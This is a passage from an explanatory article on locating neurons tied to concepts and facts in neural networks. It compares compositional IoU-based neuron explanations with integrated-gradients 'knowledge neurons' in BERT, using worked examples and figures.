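# Locating neurons for chosen concepts and facts in language models

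## Neurons, concepts and two ways to link them

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. Some start with something they can already name, such as the word "nobody" or the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and search the network for the individual units, called neurons, that are associated with it. Two papers are now standard examples of this approach. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) matched neurons in an image classifier and a language classifier to logical combinations of labelled concepts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) measured which neurons in BERT, a language model that fills in blanked-out words, raise the probability of the correct answer to a factual prompt. Later papers sometimes cite the two together, but they link neurons to concepts in different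 ways, and a reader who misses the difference can easily mistake a correlation for a cause.

### The neurons of an MLP layer

The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" for the output of a single dimension of any component in a network. A neuron's activation is its value on a given input. In work on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, "neuron" usually refers only to the intermediate units of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which some papers call an FFN (feed-forward network). A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately.

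They account for a lot of the model. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, count $8d^2$ weights in a typical MLP layer against $4d^2$ in the attention part, where $d$ is the length of the token vector. Leaving out constant bias terms, they write the layer as two matrices with a nonlinearity between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

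Here $x$ is the incoming token vector, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $K$ and $V$, and $f$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The layer takes the dot product of $x$ with $k_i$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and applies $f$ to get the activation of neuron $i$. It multiplies each $v_i$ by its neuron's activation and adds up the results for all $d_m$ neurons. For example, if $f$ is ReLU and $x \cdot k_i$ is 3, neuron $i$ adds $3v_i$ to the output. It adds nothing if the product is −1. The base version of BERT has 12 such layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

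So each neuron has a row of $K$ that determines when it fires and a row of $V$ that determines what it adds to the output. Geva and colleagues call these rows keys and values, by analogy with a memory in which a matching key retrieves a stored value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates this description with the bias terms included. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) adds that recent models often put a further gating step between the activations and the second matrix. This changes how a model computes the activations, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

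Geva and colleagues tested whether a person can make sense of the keys and values, which the formula alone does not guarantee. They used a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly sampled keys, they retrieved the 25 text fragments with the highest activation and asked graduate students in language processing to describe any pattern shared by at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in layer 1 activated on text ending in "substitutes", and a key in layer 16 activated on text about television shows. Three matching fragments out of 25 is a lenient requirement, and only one student judged each key, but the patterns covered 65–80% of the fragments. The students described 3.6 patterns per key on average, so most neurons seem not to have had a single clear meaning.

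The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word matched the word that came next in the key's highest-scoring fragment. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% from layer 11 upward. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but it covers a small minority of neurons. They suggest that the lower layers may use different coordinates from the output vocabulary, in which case the conversion would miss whatever those values encode. A single neuron also usually does not determine what a layer adds. A typical input activated 10–50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it.

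Dai and colleagues started from the key-value picture. They reasoned that if an MLP layer works like a memory, it may store factual knowledge, and particular neurons may express particular facts.

### Meters and breakers

Finding the neuron for a concept is like finding which circuit on an unlabelled electrical panel feeds the oven, when each circuit has a meter and a breaker. "The oven is on" is the *concept*, a property that either holds or does not hold at a given moment. The reading on a meter is an *activation*. Identifying the oven's circuit is *localisation*. Switching off a breaker to see what stops working is an *intervention*, and because it cuts the current to zero, it is also an *ablation*.

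One way to search is to watch the meters for a week, note when the oven is on, and keep the meter that matches best. This may well turn up the extractor fan, because whoever cooks also switches on the fan. The other way is to flip breakers while the oven is running. This rules out the fan, but it can also mislead, because the main breaker stops the oven along with everything else in the house.

A concept can be as small as "the second sentence contains the word *sleeping*". For Dai and colleagues, it is a relational fact, a triple such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). Researchers can switch a neuron off, but they can also intervene in other ways. Dai and colleagues both zeroed and doubled activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a localisation contest in which the standard intervention was to give a component the value it would have had on a counterfactual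 input.

### How the neuron was chosen, and when the concept was

The panel example mixes two independent questions. The first is whether a researcher chose a neuron because it is active when the concept is present or because changing it changes the output. The second is whether anyone had chosen the concept before the search began. The owner of the house was looking for the oven from the start, but she could instead have grouped the meters that rise and fall together and then worked out what each group was for.

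| | Chosen by co-occurrence | Chosen by effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept fixed beforehand** | Mu and Andreas: overlap between the inputs where a neuron is active and the inputs where a labelled concept is present | Dai and colleagues: a neuron's contribution to the probability of the correct answer |
| **Concept not fixed beforehand** | Matrix factorisation of activations, as in Shafran and colleagues: groups of neurons that fire together, named afterwards | Ablation scored by overall model loss: neurons whose removal does the most damage |

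The bottom right cell is the least familiar. The researcher sets neurons to zero and keeps those whose removal reduces the model's overall performance the most. The search uses no concept, so the researcher still has to find out what these neurons do. If the researcher instead looks for neurons whose removal flips the prediction of one output class, the same method belongs in the cell above, because the class serves as the chosen concept. Sajjad and colleagues describe both uses.

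The columns record how a researcher *selected* the neurons, regardless of any later tests. For example, Shafran and colleagues group neurons by co-occurrence, then intervene on the groups to see whether the model's text changes. This order is common. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe that many early neuron studies checked their findings with interventions, but few of the methods were causal by design.

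*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) identifies a drawback of the methods in the upper row, which match neurons to supplied concepts. These methods rely on the user to anticipate what the concepts might be.

### A perfect match with no effect

Why should anyone care how a neuron was chosen, if it fits the concept well? The language classifier of Mu and Andreas makes the answer easy to see. It is not a transformer. It reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The neurons under study sit in its last hidden layer, so each one connects directly to the three possible verdicts. Leaving out constants, the score for verdict $c$ is

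$$s_c = \sum_n w_{c,n}\,a_n$$

where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_{c,n}$ is the weight from that neuron to that verdict.

Suppose that a neuron is active exactly when the hypothesis contains "nobody", so its overlap with the concept is perfect, but its three outgoing weights are all zero. Then $w_{c,n}a_n$ is zero on every input, and changing the activation doesn't change any of the three scores. A search by co-occurrence puts this neuron at the top of the list, even though a search by effect gives it a score of zero. The same thing happens in a transformer's MLP layer when $v_i$ is the zero vector.

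Trained networks seldom contain such clear cases, but a neuron in them can fit a concept better than another neuron does and still have less influence on the output. Mu and Andreas report both measures for some of their neurons. Unit 39, which is associated with "nobody" in the hypothesis, has an overlap score of 0.465 and a weight of −0.117 towards entailment. The best formula for unit 473 has a higher overlap, 0.586, but none of the unit's weights is larger than 0.050 in either direction. These two neurons were hand-picked, so they only illustrate the point.

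In a larger comparison, Dai and colleagues picked one set of neurons for each fact by effect and, as a baseline, another set by how active they were on prompts about the fact. Zeroing the neurons picked by effect cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for the baseline neurons. High activation is evidently a poor guide to effect, but the baseline was weak. Its neurons were nearly as active on random text as on text that stated the fact, so they were not tracking the fact.

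Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ran a fairer test in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They used three methods to rank the 768 dimensions of a layer's output in a multilingual BERT for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. For each ranking, they measured how well a separate classifier could predict the attribute from the top neurons, and how well changing those neurons changed the attribute in the model's own output, for example from "makes" to "made". The ranking that did best at prediction with small sets of neurons generally did worst at changing the output. A simple ranking by difference in average activation usually did worse at prediction but best at changing the output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. The average-activation ranking is itself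 a co-occurrence method, so choosing neurons by co-occurrence can find ones the model uses, but doesn't guarantee it.

Their results also complicate the other column, because the effect they measured depended on how they changed the neurons. Zeroing 50 neurons chosen for Spanish gender raised the error rate to just 1%, and none of the errors was a change of gender. When they instead shifted the same 50 neurons towards the average for the other gender, errors rose to 49%, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. If they had only zeroed the neurons, they would have concluded that these neurons did nothing.

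Work on newer models has found the same split. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features, which are directions in activation space rather than single neurons, on how well they follow the input and how strongly they affect the output. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, the features that follow the input well are mostly in early layers and those that strongly affect the output are in later ones, so the two searches would tend to find features in different layers. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) accordingly treats features selected from recorded activations only as candidates, and makes its causal claims after intervening on them.

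### How surveys sort the methods

In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues sort neuron analysis methods into five families and grade each method on several attributes, including whether the interpretation has a connection to the model's prediction. They class Mu and Andreas's method as corpus-based, with a "no" for causation, and Dai and colleagues' method as causation-based, with a "yes". The survey is slightly inaccurate in presenting Mu and Andreas as starting from a concept and returning neurons, since their procedure starts from a neuron and returns the best-fitting formula. The "no" is still correct because the overlap score is the same in both directions. Mu and Andreas themselves warn readers against taking their explanations as "causal proof that a model is encoding a concept".

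*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) similarly separates explanations based on similarity (Mu and Andreas) from those based on causal relationships (Dai and colleagues). Its causal group is wider, because it includes studies that change the *input* and observe the neuron, which Sajjad and colleagues class as corpus-based methods. Such studies show what activates a neuron, so the "nobody" neuron with zero outgoing weights would pass them easily. The narrower grouping is therefore more useful for studying what a neuron does to the output.

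Both surveys also cover an older technique, the probing classifier. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's activations, and treated the neurons with the largest classifier weights as the important ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the standard objection that a probe can show that information is likely present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

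Shafran and colleagues cite the methods of Mu and Andreas and of Dai and colleagues together, despite their differences, when contrasting earlier work with their own. They describe the earlier methods as generally tied to "predefined concepts or neuron-level attribution" instead of recovering features from the structure of the activations. The two methods are similar in that someone has to supply the target, which is a list of labelled concepts for Mu and Andreas and a fact with its correct answer for Dai and colleagues. Neither method can find a concept or fact that nobody supplied.

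## Matching neurons to logical combinations of listed concepts

Mu and Andreas extended an older method that gives each neuron in an image network a single label. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged several image collections into one, Broden, with labels for about 1,200 visual concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so they show exactly where in the picture a lamp is. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues took the image regions where its activation was in its highest 0.5% and measured how much they overlapped with the regions labelled with each concept. They counted the neuron as a detector if its best match scored above 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

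That is a low bar, so the human ratings of the labels matter. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the highest convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons. A layer of 256 neurons is a 256-dimensional space with the neurons as its axes. If most directions in that space matched some concept, the neurons would not be special. When they rotated the space at random, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer carries exactly the same information. In that network, at least, training had lined up concepts with individual neurons.

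A single label can still be too coarse, so Mu and Andreas used logical formulas as labels. They labeled one neuron "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" because it responds to water that isn't blue, which no single entry in Broden covers. They applied the method to text as well as images.

### Scoring the overlap

To compare activations with concepts, Mu and Andreas turn the activations into a binary mask $M_n(x)$, which is 1 if neuron $n$ exceeds a threshold on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, so it does not record how strongly the neuron fired. In their text model the threshold is zero, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. In their image model they follow Bau and colleagues and keep the top 0.5% of pixel positions.

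A concept $C(x)$ is also 1 or 0 on each input. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}(n,C)=\frac{\text{number of inputs where } M_n(x)=1 \text{ and } C(x)=1}{\text{number of inputs where } M_n(x)=1 \text{ or } C(x)=1}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 600 of 10,000 sentence pairs. The word "sleeping" occurs in the second sentence of 200 pairs, and the neuron is active on 120 of those. The neuron is active or the word is present in 600 + 200 − 120 = 680 pairs, so the IoU is 120/680, or 0.18. "Sitting" occurs in 150 further pairs, and the neuron is active on 90 of them, so the formula "sleeping OR sitting" raises the IoU to 210/740, or 0.28. Excluding a few pairs where the neuron is mostly inactive, such as those whose first sentence contains "sits", raises it slightly more.

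| Formula | Pairs where it holds | Pairs where the neuron is also active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 200 | 120 | 120/680 = 0.18 |
| sleeping OR sitting | 350 | 210 | 210/740 = 0.28 |
| (sleeping OR sitting) AND NOT "sits" in the first sentence | 290 | 200 | 200/690 = 0.29 |
| a formula that is always true | 10,000 | 600 | 600/10,000 = 0.06 |

The last row shows why raw overlap would not work as a score. A formula that holds everywhere overlaps with all 600 active pairs, but it describes the neuron badly, and the large union lowers its score.

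Adding a word to a formula with OR can raise the IoU even if the neuron is inactive on most of the pairs the word adds. If the word adds $a$ pairs where the neuron is active and $b$ where it is not, the score changes from $I/U$ to $(I+a)/(U+b)$, because the active pairs were already in the union. The score therefore rises whenever $a/b$ is larger than the current IoU. For example, adding a word with 100 new pairs to "sleeping OR sitting" would raise the score even if the neuron were active on just 25 of them (235/815 = 0.288). That 25% is still well above the 6% of all pairs on which this neuron is active, so the word has some relation to the neuron's activity. But a formula can keep growing by collecting words to which the neuron mostly doesn't respond.

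La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially, and they recommend reporting other measures alongside it. Two of these can be calculated from the example. "Sleeping OR sitting" accounts for 210 of the neuron's 600 active pairs (35%), and the neuron is active on 210 of the formula's 350 pairs (60%). The IoU of 0.28 alone doesn't show which of these percentages is lower.

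*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) surveys other scores that researchers use, including precision, recall, F1, AUC and several kinds of correlation. Replacing IoU with F1, the harmonic mean of the 35% and the 60%, would never change a neuron's best label, because F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, which always rises with IoU. Correlation with the raw activations could change the best label, because it needs no threshold.

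### Searching for the best formula

For each neuron $n$, Mu and Andreas look for the formula $L$ with the highest score:

$$L^{*}(n)=\arg\max_{L}\ \mathrm{IoU}(n,L)$$

They can't try every formula. Their text experiment has a little over 4,000 concepts, and joining three of them with AND, OR or AND NOT gives more than 500 billion possibilities. They use a beam search instead, which works like this:

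1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept in the list, using each operator in turn.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach a chosen maximum length, counted in concepts.

With 4,000 concepts and three operators, the search scores about 120,000 formulas per round, which is manageable. However, it may miss the best formula, because two concepts that score badly alone but well together may both be dropped in the first round.

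The equation is used to search over concepts for a fixed neuron, but the scores for single concepts can also be used to search over neurons for a fixed concept. These scores form a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each concept, so the best label for a neuron can be found in its row and the best neuron for a concept in its column.

The two readings can disagree even though they use the same scores. The neuron that scores highest for "sitting" may score even higher for "sleeping", so it would not be labeled "sitting". Many neurons may also share a label. In the image model, "pool table" was the best single concept for 15 of 512 neurons, so a search for one pool-table neuron would have 15 candidates, even without considering neurons with a different best label. For compound formulas, most of the scores in the column are never computed, because a beam search scores a formula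 only on the neuron being explained. Finding the best neuron for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" would require scoring that formula separately on every neuron.

Such repeated labels disappear as the formulas grow. With single concepts, only 42% of the labels in the image model belonged to just one neuron, but at length ten every neuron had a unique formula. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that neurons are quite specialised. This is weak evidence, because two neurons that behave almost alike will rarely get exactly the same formula when billions are available. In the text model, one repeated formula requires a noun in the first sentence, at most 50% word overlap and no "outside" in the second sentence. Another differs only in requiring the noun in the second sentence. Nearly every sentence contains a noun, so the two formulas match nearly the same sentence pairs, yet they count as different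 concepts.

### The sentence-pair classifier

Mu and Andreas trained their sentence-pair classifier on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis, each labelled entailment, contradiction or neither ("neutral"). The classifier is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads each sentence word by word in both directions and turns it into a vector of 512 numbers. The model combines the two vectors, their product and their difference into one vector of 2,048 numbers. It then passes this vector through two layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to predict one of the three labels.

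Mu and Andreas probed the 1,024 neurons of the second of those layers. Each neuron has one activation per sentence pair, whereas a neuron in a transformer's MLP layer has one per token. Their results therefore describe how a small classifier labels sentence pairs and are not direct evidence of where a large language model stores its knowledge.

They computed the masks on the 10,000 pairs of the SNLI validation set. Their list of concepts contained the 2,000 most common words and the part-of-speech tags, each in two versions, one for the premise and one for the hypothesis. It also had four concepts for word overlap, which hold when the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words. Besides AND, OR and NOT, they allowed a NEIGHBORS operator, which replaces a word with the five words closest to it in a standard set of word vectors. They analysed only neurons active on at least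 500 pairs, because many neurons rarely or never fired.

Several neurons turned out to follow crude rules about words:

| Neuron | When it tends to be active | IoU | Weight towards entailment | Weight towards contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | "nobody" in the hypothesis | 0.465 | −0.117 | 0.047 |
| 15 | "sitting", "sleeping" or "eating" in the hypothesis | 0.239 | −0.083 | 0.086 |
| 133 | words related to "couch", or "indoors", in the hypothesis | 0.202 | −0.125 | 0.088 |
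| 870 | "man" in the premise but not in the hypothesis | 0.123 | −0.046 | 0.040 |
| 99 | more than 75% word overlap | 0.118 | 0.043 | −0.021 |

These rules work on SNLI, though none of them is a sound way to judge entailment. "Nobody" and "sleeping" have the strongest statistical link to the contradiction label in the corpus, presumably because using either word is a quick way to contradict a description of people doing things. A classifier can score well on such data by relying on these words and largely ignoring the premise.

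The gender neuron, 870, shows how a formula with a low IoU can miss pairs that strongly activate the neuron. One of the pairs that activate it most strongly has the premise "A guy pointing at a giant blackberry" and a hypothesis about a woman. The formula is false for this pair because the premise doesn't contain "man" and the rest of the formula, which also mentions eating and dancing, doesn't apply. The neuron seems to track a switch from a male to a female subject, which the formula roughly approximates using words from the list.

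A high IoU can be misleading too. Unit 473 has an IoU of 0.586, the highest among the examples that Mu and Andreas discuss. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis, which is true of almost every pair in the data. When a formula holds nearly everywhere, its IoU is close to the share of pairs on which the neuron is active, so the 0.586 probably shows little more than that the neuron fires on somewhat over half of all inputs. Mu and Andreas mark this neuron as "unclear" and rightly say that their concepts don't explain it well.

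### Interpretability and accuracy

Mu and Andreas tested whether the model is more accurate when neurons with clear labels are active. For each neuron, they measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs where it was active, then correlated this accuracy with the neuron's IoU. In the text model, the correlation was −0.60 using formulas of up to three concepts, so the model tended to do worse when the easily explained neurons were active. They suggest that a short formula over words is too simple to judge entailment correctly, so a neuron that fits one well is probably relying on a spurious pattern. The correlation was strongest with the shortest formulas, which is consistent with this explanation.

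The image model gave the opposite result, with a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy. Mu and Andreas probed the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier with 1,105 concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. These concepts were objects, parts, colours and scenes, which are relevant to recognising a scene, whereas the presence of "nobody" is not a good reason to predict a contradiction. Whether interpretable neurons go with good performance thus depends on which concepts are in the list.

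The image model's IoU values are low partly because the threshold is set so that the mask covers only 0.5% of pixel positions. If a concept covers 2% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.25, even if the mask lies entirely within the concept.

Both correlations compare neurons with one another, and neither shows that a neuron causes errors. Pairs with "nobody" in the hypothesis might be harder for reasons unrelated to neuron 39, and any neuron that responds to the word would then be associated with low accuracy. Testing whether neuron 39 causes the errors would require switching it off and checking whether accuracy on those pairs improves.

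### Editing the input

Mu and Andreas ran a test in which they changed the input rather than the neurons. They used a neuron's formula to design a small edit that should mislead the model, which they call a "copy-paste" adversarial example. For neuron 39, they started with a premise describing three women preparing a meal and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking", which the model correctly labeled entailment. They then changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". This made the correct answer neutral, because the premise doesn't rule out other cooks, but the model switched to contradiction, as the formula would suggest. Adding "near a couch" to a hypothesis about women around a table had the same effect, in line with neuron 133's formula.

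They show four text examples, and the prediction changed only in these two. In the others, they edited the premise so that the correct answer changed, but the model's answer did not. For neuron 15, for example, the hypothesis was "A blond woman is sitting down". They deleted the part of the premise in which the woman reaches down into a golf hole. Nothing then contradicted the hypothesis, but the model still answered contradiction. This fits a classifier that reacts to "sitting" and neglects the premise. It is a different sort of evidence, though, because the words that should activate the neuron were there before and after the edit.

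Even the successful edits don't show that neuron 39 flipped the verdict. Adding "nobody" changes the vector for the whole sentence and potentially the activations of all 1,024 neurons in the layer. The verdict might flip because of neuron 39, other neurons that respond to "nobody", or all of them together. A researcher studying the imaginary "nobody" neuron with zero outgoing weights would arrive at the same edit, and it would work just as well.

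In one image example, a neuron that responds to non-blue water contributes to the label "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, the network's label changed to "grotto". The same edit caused the same mistake in several other networks trained on the same images. Those networks don't contain that neuron, so the edit doesn't test it in particular. Mu and Andreas attribute the shared mistake to biases in the training data. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label to "clean room" in the probed network but not consistently in the others, which fits an explanation specific to that network a little better.

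A direct test would be to set neuron 39 to zero on the sentence with "nobody", or to raise it on the original sentence to the value it has when "nobody" is present. Every other neuron in the layer would stay the same, so any change in the verdict must come from neuron 39.

Because the probed neurons feed directly into this model's verdicts, the published numbers allow a rough estimate of a neuron's effect without a new experiment. Neuron 15 has an activation of about 30 on one of its example pairs. With the weights in the table above, it raises the contradiction score relative to the entailment score by about 30 × (0.086 + 0.083), or 5. The model converts scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them, so removing the neuron would reduce the odds of contradiction against entailment more than a hundredfold on that pair. This is better evidence of an effect than the edits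 are, but it doesn't show whether the verdict would change, because that depends on all the other neurons too. The pair also activates the neuron unusually strongly.

Mu and Andreas warn that their explanations aren't causal proof of a concept, and that failing to find a matching neuron doesn't prove the model lacks the concept. The concept may be missing from the list, or it may be spread over several neurons. Sajjad and colleagues point out that methods of this type score each neuron on its own, so they can't identify a group that works together. Mu and Andreas advise particular care when using the method to look for bias in a model, where wrongly concluding that there is none could do harm.

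*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) makes the input test more systematic. It feeds a neuron's label to a text-to-image model and checks whether the generated pictures activate the neuron more than ordinary pictures do. The paper tests this method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. A score of 1 means perfect separation from ordinary pictures, and 0.5 means chance. In a ResNet-18, correct labels scored 0.98 on average and random labels scored 0.47. The method catches labels that merely happen to fit the original data set. But like the edits, it tests only how the neuron responds to inputs, not its effect on the model's output.

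### Later algorithms for image networks

Follow-up work has focused on the search and the list of concepts, and the main examples all concern vision models. La Rosa and colleagues questioned looking only at a neuron's highest activations. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each. In a ResNet-18, the lowest range almost always got a generic label such as "black OR blue OR grey". The same search on untrained networks gave labels of this kind in every range, so the algorithm returns them when there is nothing to find. Yet the lowest activation range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest activation range. Unit 473 in the text model seems to have the same problem.

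They also made the search faster. Before computing a formula's exact score, their algorithm estimates the highest score the formula could have, based on the sizes and positions of the concepts in each image, and skips formulas that can't beat the best one so far. This reduced the number of formulas scored exactly from about 40,000 per neuron to 129, and the time per neuron from over an hour to under two minutes.

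A faster beam search can still miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, use upper limits of this kind to search all formulas up to a fixed length. In the worked example, "sleeping" overlaps with 120 of the neuron's 600 active pairs, and adding conditions with AND cannot increase that number. No formula of this form can score above 120/600, or 0.20, so once the search has found "sleeping OR sitting" at 0.28, it can discard all such formulas without computing their scores.

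La Rosa and Gilpin found that, on Broden with formulas of three concepts, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The loss in score was small. In the ResNet, the optimal formulas raised the average IoU for the affected neurons from 0.073 to 0.077. Poor search therefore seems unlikely to explain the low scores in Mu and Andreas's image experiment.

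The change in meaning can matter more than the change in score. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The data contain no such examples, so nothing supports that reading. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU without that implication.

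These methods still need human-labelled data. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human annotators with a segmentation model, which outlines any object the user names. The user still has to write the list of concepts, but can change it without having anyone label the images again.

They tested this on a network that classifies bird species, for which they had no suitable human annotations. Probing the network with annotated images of rooms and streets instead gave some neurons labels such as "pool table". That label had an IoU of 0.328, which would count as an excellent match in the image experiments above, even though pool tables have nothing to do with identifying birds. In a study with 100 participants, these labels scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, while labels from the new method scored 4.30.

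Even where human annotations exist, the choice of annotator affects the explanations. La Rosa and Gilpin compared human annotations with those from a segmentation model on a scene classifier and found similar average scores for the highest activations, 0.070 with human annotations and 0.079 with the segmentation model. But the explanations shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" in one and "video player" in the other, while others came from errors by the segmentation model, which often labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. The neurons and images were the same in both cases, so a neuron's label depends partly on how a person or model outlined and named the regions of the images.

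These improvements may not carry over to text. The optimal search relies on pixels that carry only one label, because it can count those exactly. A sentence pair nearly always satisfies many concepts at once, since every word and part of speech in it counts as a concept. La Rosa and Gilpin say their algorithm may become much slower in cases like Mu and Andreas's text experiment, and they leave language models to future work. It is therefore still unknown how often beam search missed the best formula for the sentence classifier.

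## Finding the neurons that affect a factual answer

Mu and Andreas's overlap score compares a neuron's activations with labels and does not take the model's prediction into account. Dai and colleagues instead score each neuron by how much it contributes to the probability of one correct answer, and they call the highest-scoring neurons "knowledge neurons". Their method establishes only that these neurons affect the answer, not that they store the fact, although the name suggests they do.

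The final version of the paper appeared at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In it, Dai and colleagues described their studies as preliminary. The numbers below come from the one model they tested, the base version of BERT, which is small, with about 110 million parameters.

### From a fact to a prompt

The method starts with a relational fact, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The researcher writes the fact as a sentence and blanks out the last item to make a cloze prompt, "The capital of Ireland is ___". BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank, and the method records the probability of "Dublin".

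Each MLP neuron has a separate activation at every token position in the prompt. Dai and colleagues score only the activations at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer. There are 36,864 of these, one for each neuron in the model. The search therefore misses any contribution a neuron makes to the answer through its activation at the word "Ireland".

Some neurons that raise the probability of "Dublin" may be responding to the prompt's wording, so Dai and colleagues used several prompts for each fact. They started with ParaRel, a dataset that Elazar and colleagues released in 2021, in which experts wrote several templates for each of 38 relations. The templates for "manufacturer", for example, include "[X] is produced by [Y]", "[X] is a product of [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]". Dai and colleagues dropped the relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34 relations with an average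 of 8.63 templates each. Filling in the names gave them 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.

### Scoring one neuron

Let $P(a)$ be the probability of the correct answer when a researcher holds neuron $n$ at activation $a$ and the model computes everything after it as usual. The neuron's normal activation on this prompt is $\bar a_n$. Its attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(n)=\bar a_n\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_n)}{\partial a_n}\,d\alpha$$

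The fraction inside the integral is the gradient, or slope, of the probability with respect to the activation. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the slopes along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this technique, called integrated gradients, in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. Dai and colleagues applied it to neurons inside the model.

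A made-up neuron shows why the method doesn't just use the slope at the normal activation. Suppose the neuron's normal activation is 2 and $P(a)=\sigma(2a-1)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

| Activation | Probability of the correct answer | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.393 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.393 |
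| 1.5 | 0.881 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.090 |

This neuron raises the probability from 0.269 to 0.953, so its exact score is 0.684. An older method that needs less computation multiplies the activation by the slope of the curve at that point, which gives 2 × 0.090, or 0.18. It misses most of the effect of removing the neuron because the curve is nearly flat at an activation of 2.

If the curve were flat at 2, the method that needs less computation would give this neuron a score of zero. Integrated gradients avoids this. A Stanford course handout lists the two requirements behind the technique. *Sensitivity* means that if two inputs differ in a single feature and produce different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. *Implementation invariance* means that two models that give the same outputs for the same inputs must get identical scores, however they are written. Dai and colleagues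 chose integrated gradients because the earlier attribution methods fail at least one of these requirements.

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so they approximate it with 20 steps:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(n)\approx\frac{\bar a_n}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar a_n\right)}{\partial a_n}$$

For the made-up neuron, this sum is 0.668, about 2% below the exact score. That error is much smaller than the difference between 0.684 and 0.18.

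Adding up a curve's slopes between two points gives the difference in height between them. So when only one neuron varies, the exact score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(n)=P(\bar a_n)-P(0)$$

The exact score is the amount by which the probability falls if the researcher ablates the neuron, meaning sets it to zero. A researcher could measure this directly by running the prompt once normally and once with the neuron at zero, then subtracting, which is simpler than computing 20 gradients for the integral.

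### One neuron or a whole layer

The reason for scaling all the neurons in a layer up from zero together is probably speed. One gradient calculation returns the slopes for all 3,072 neurons in the layer, so a program that scales them together can score them all in 20 steps.

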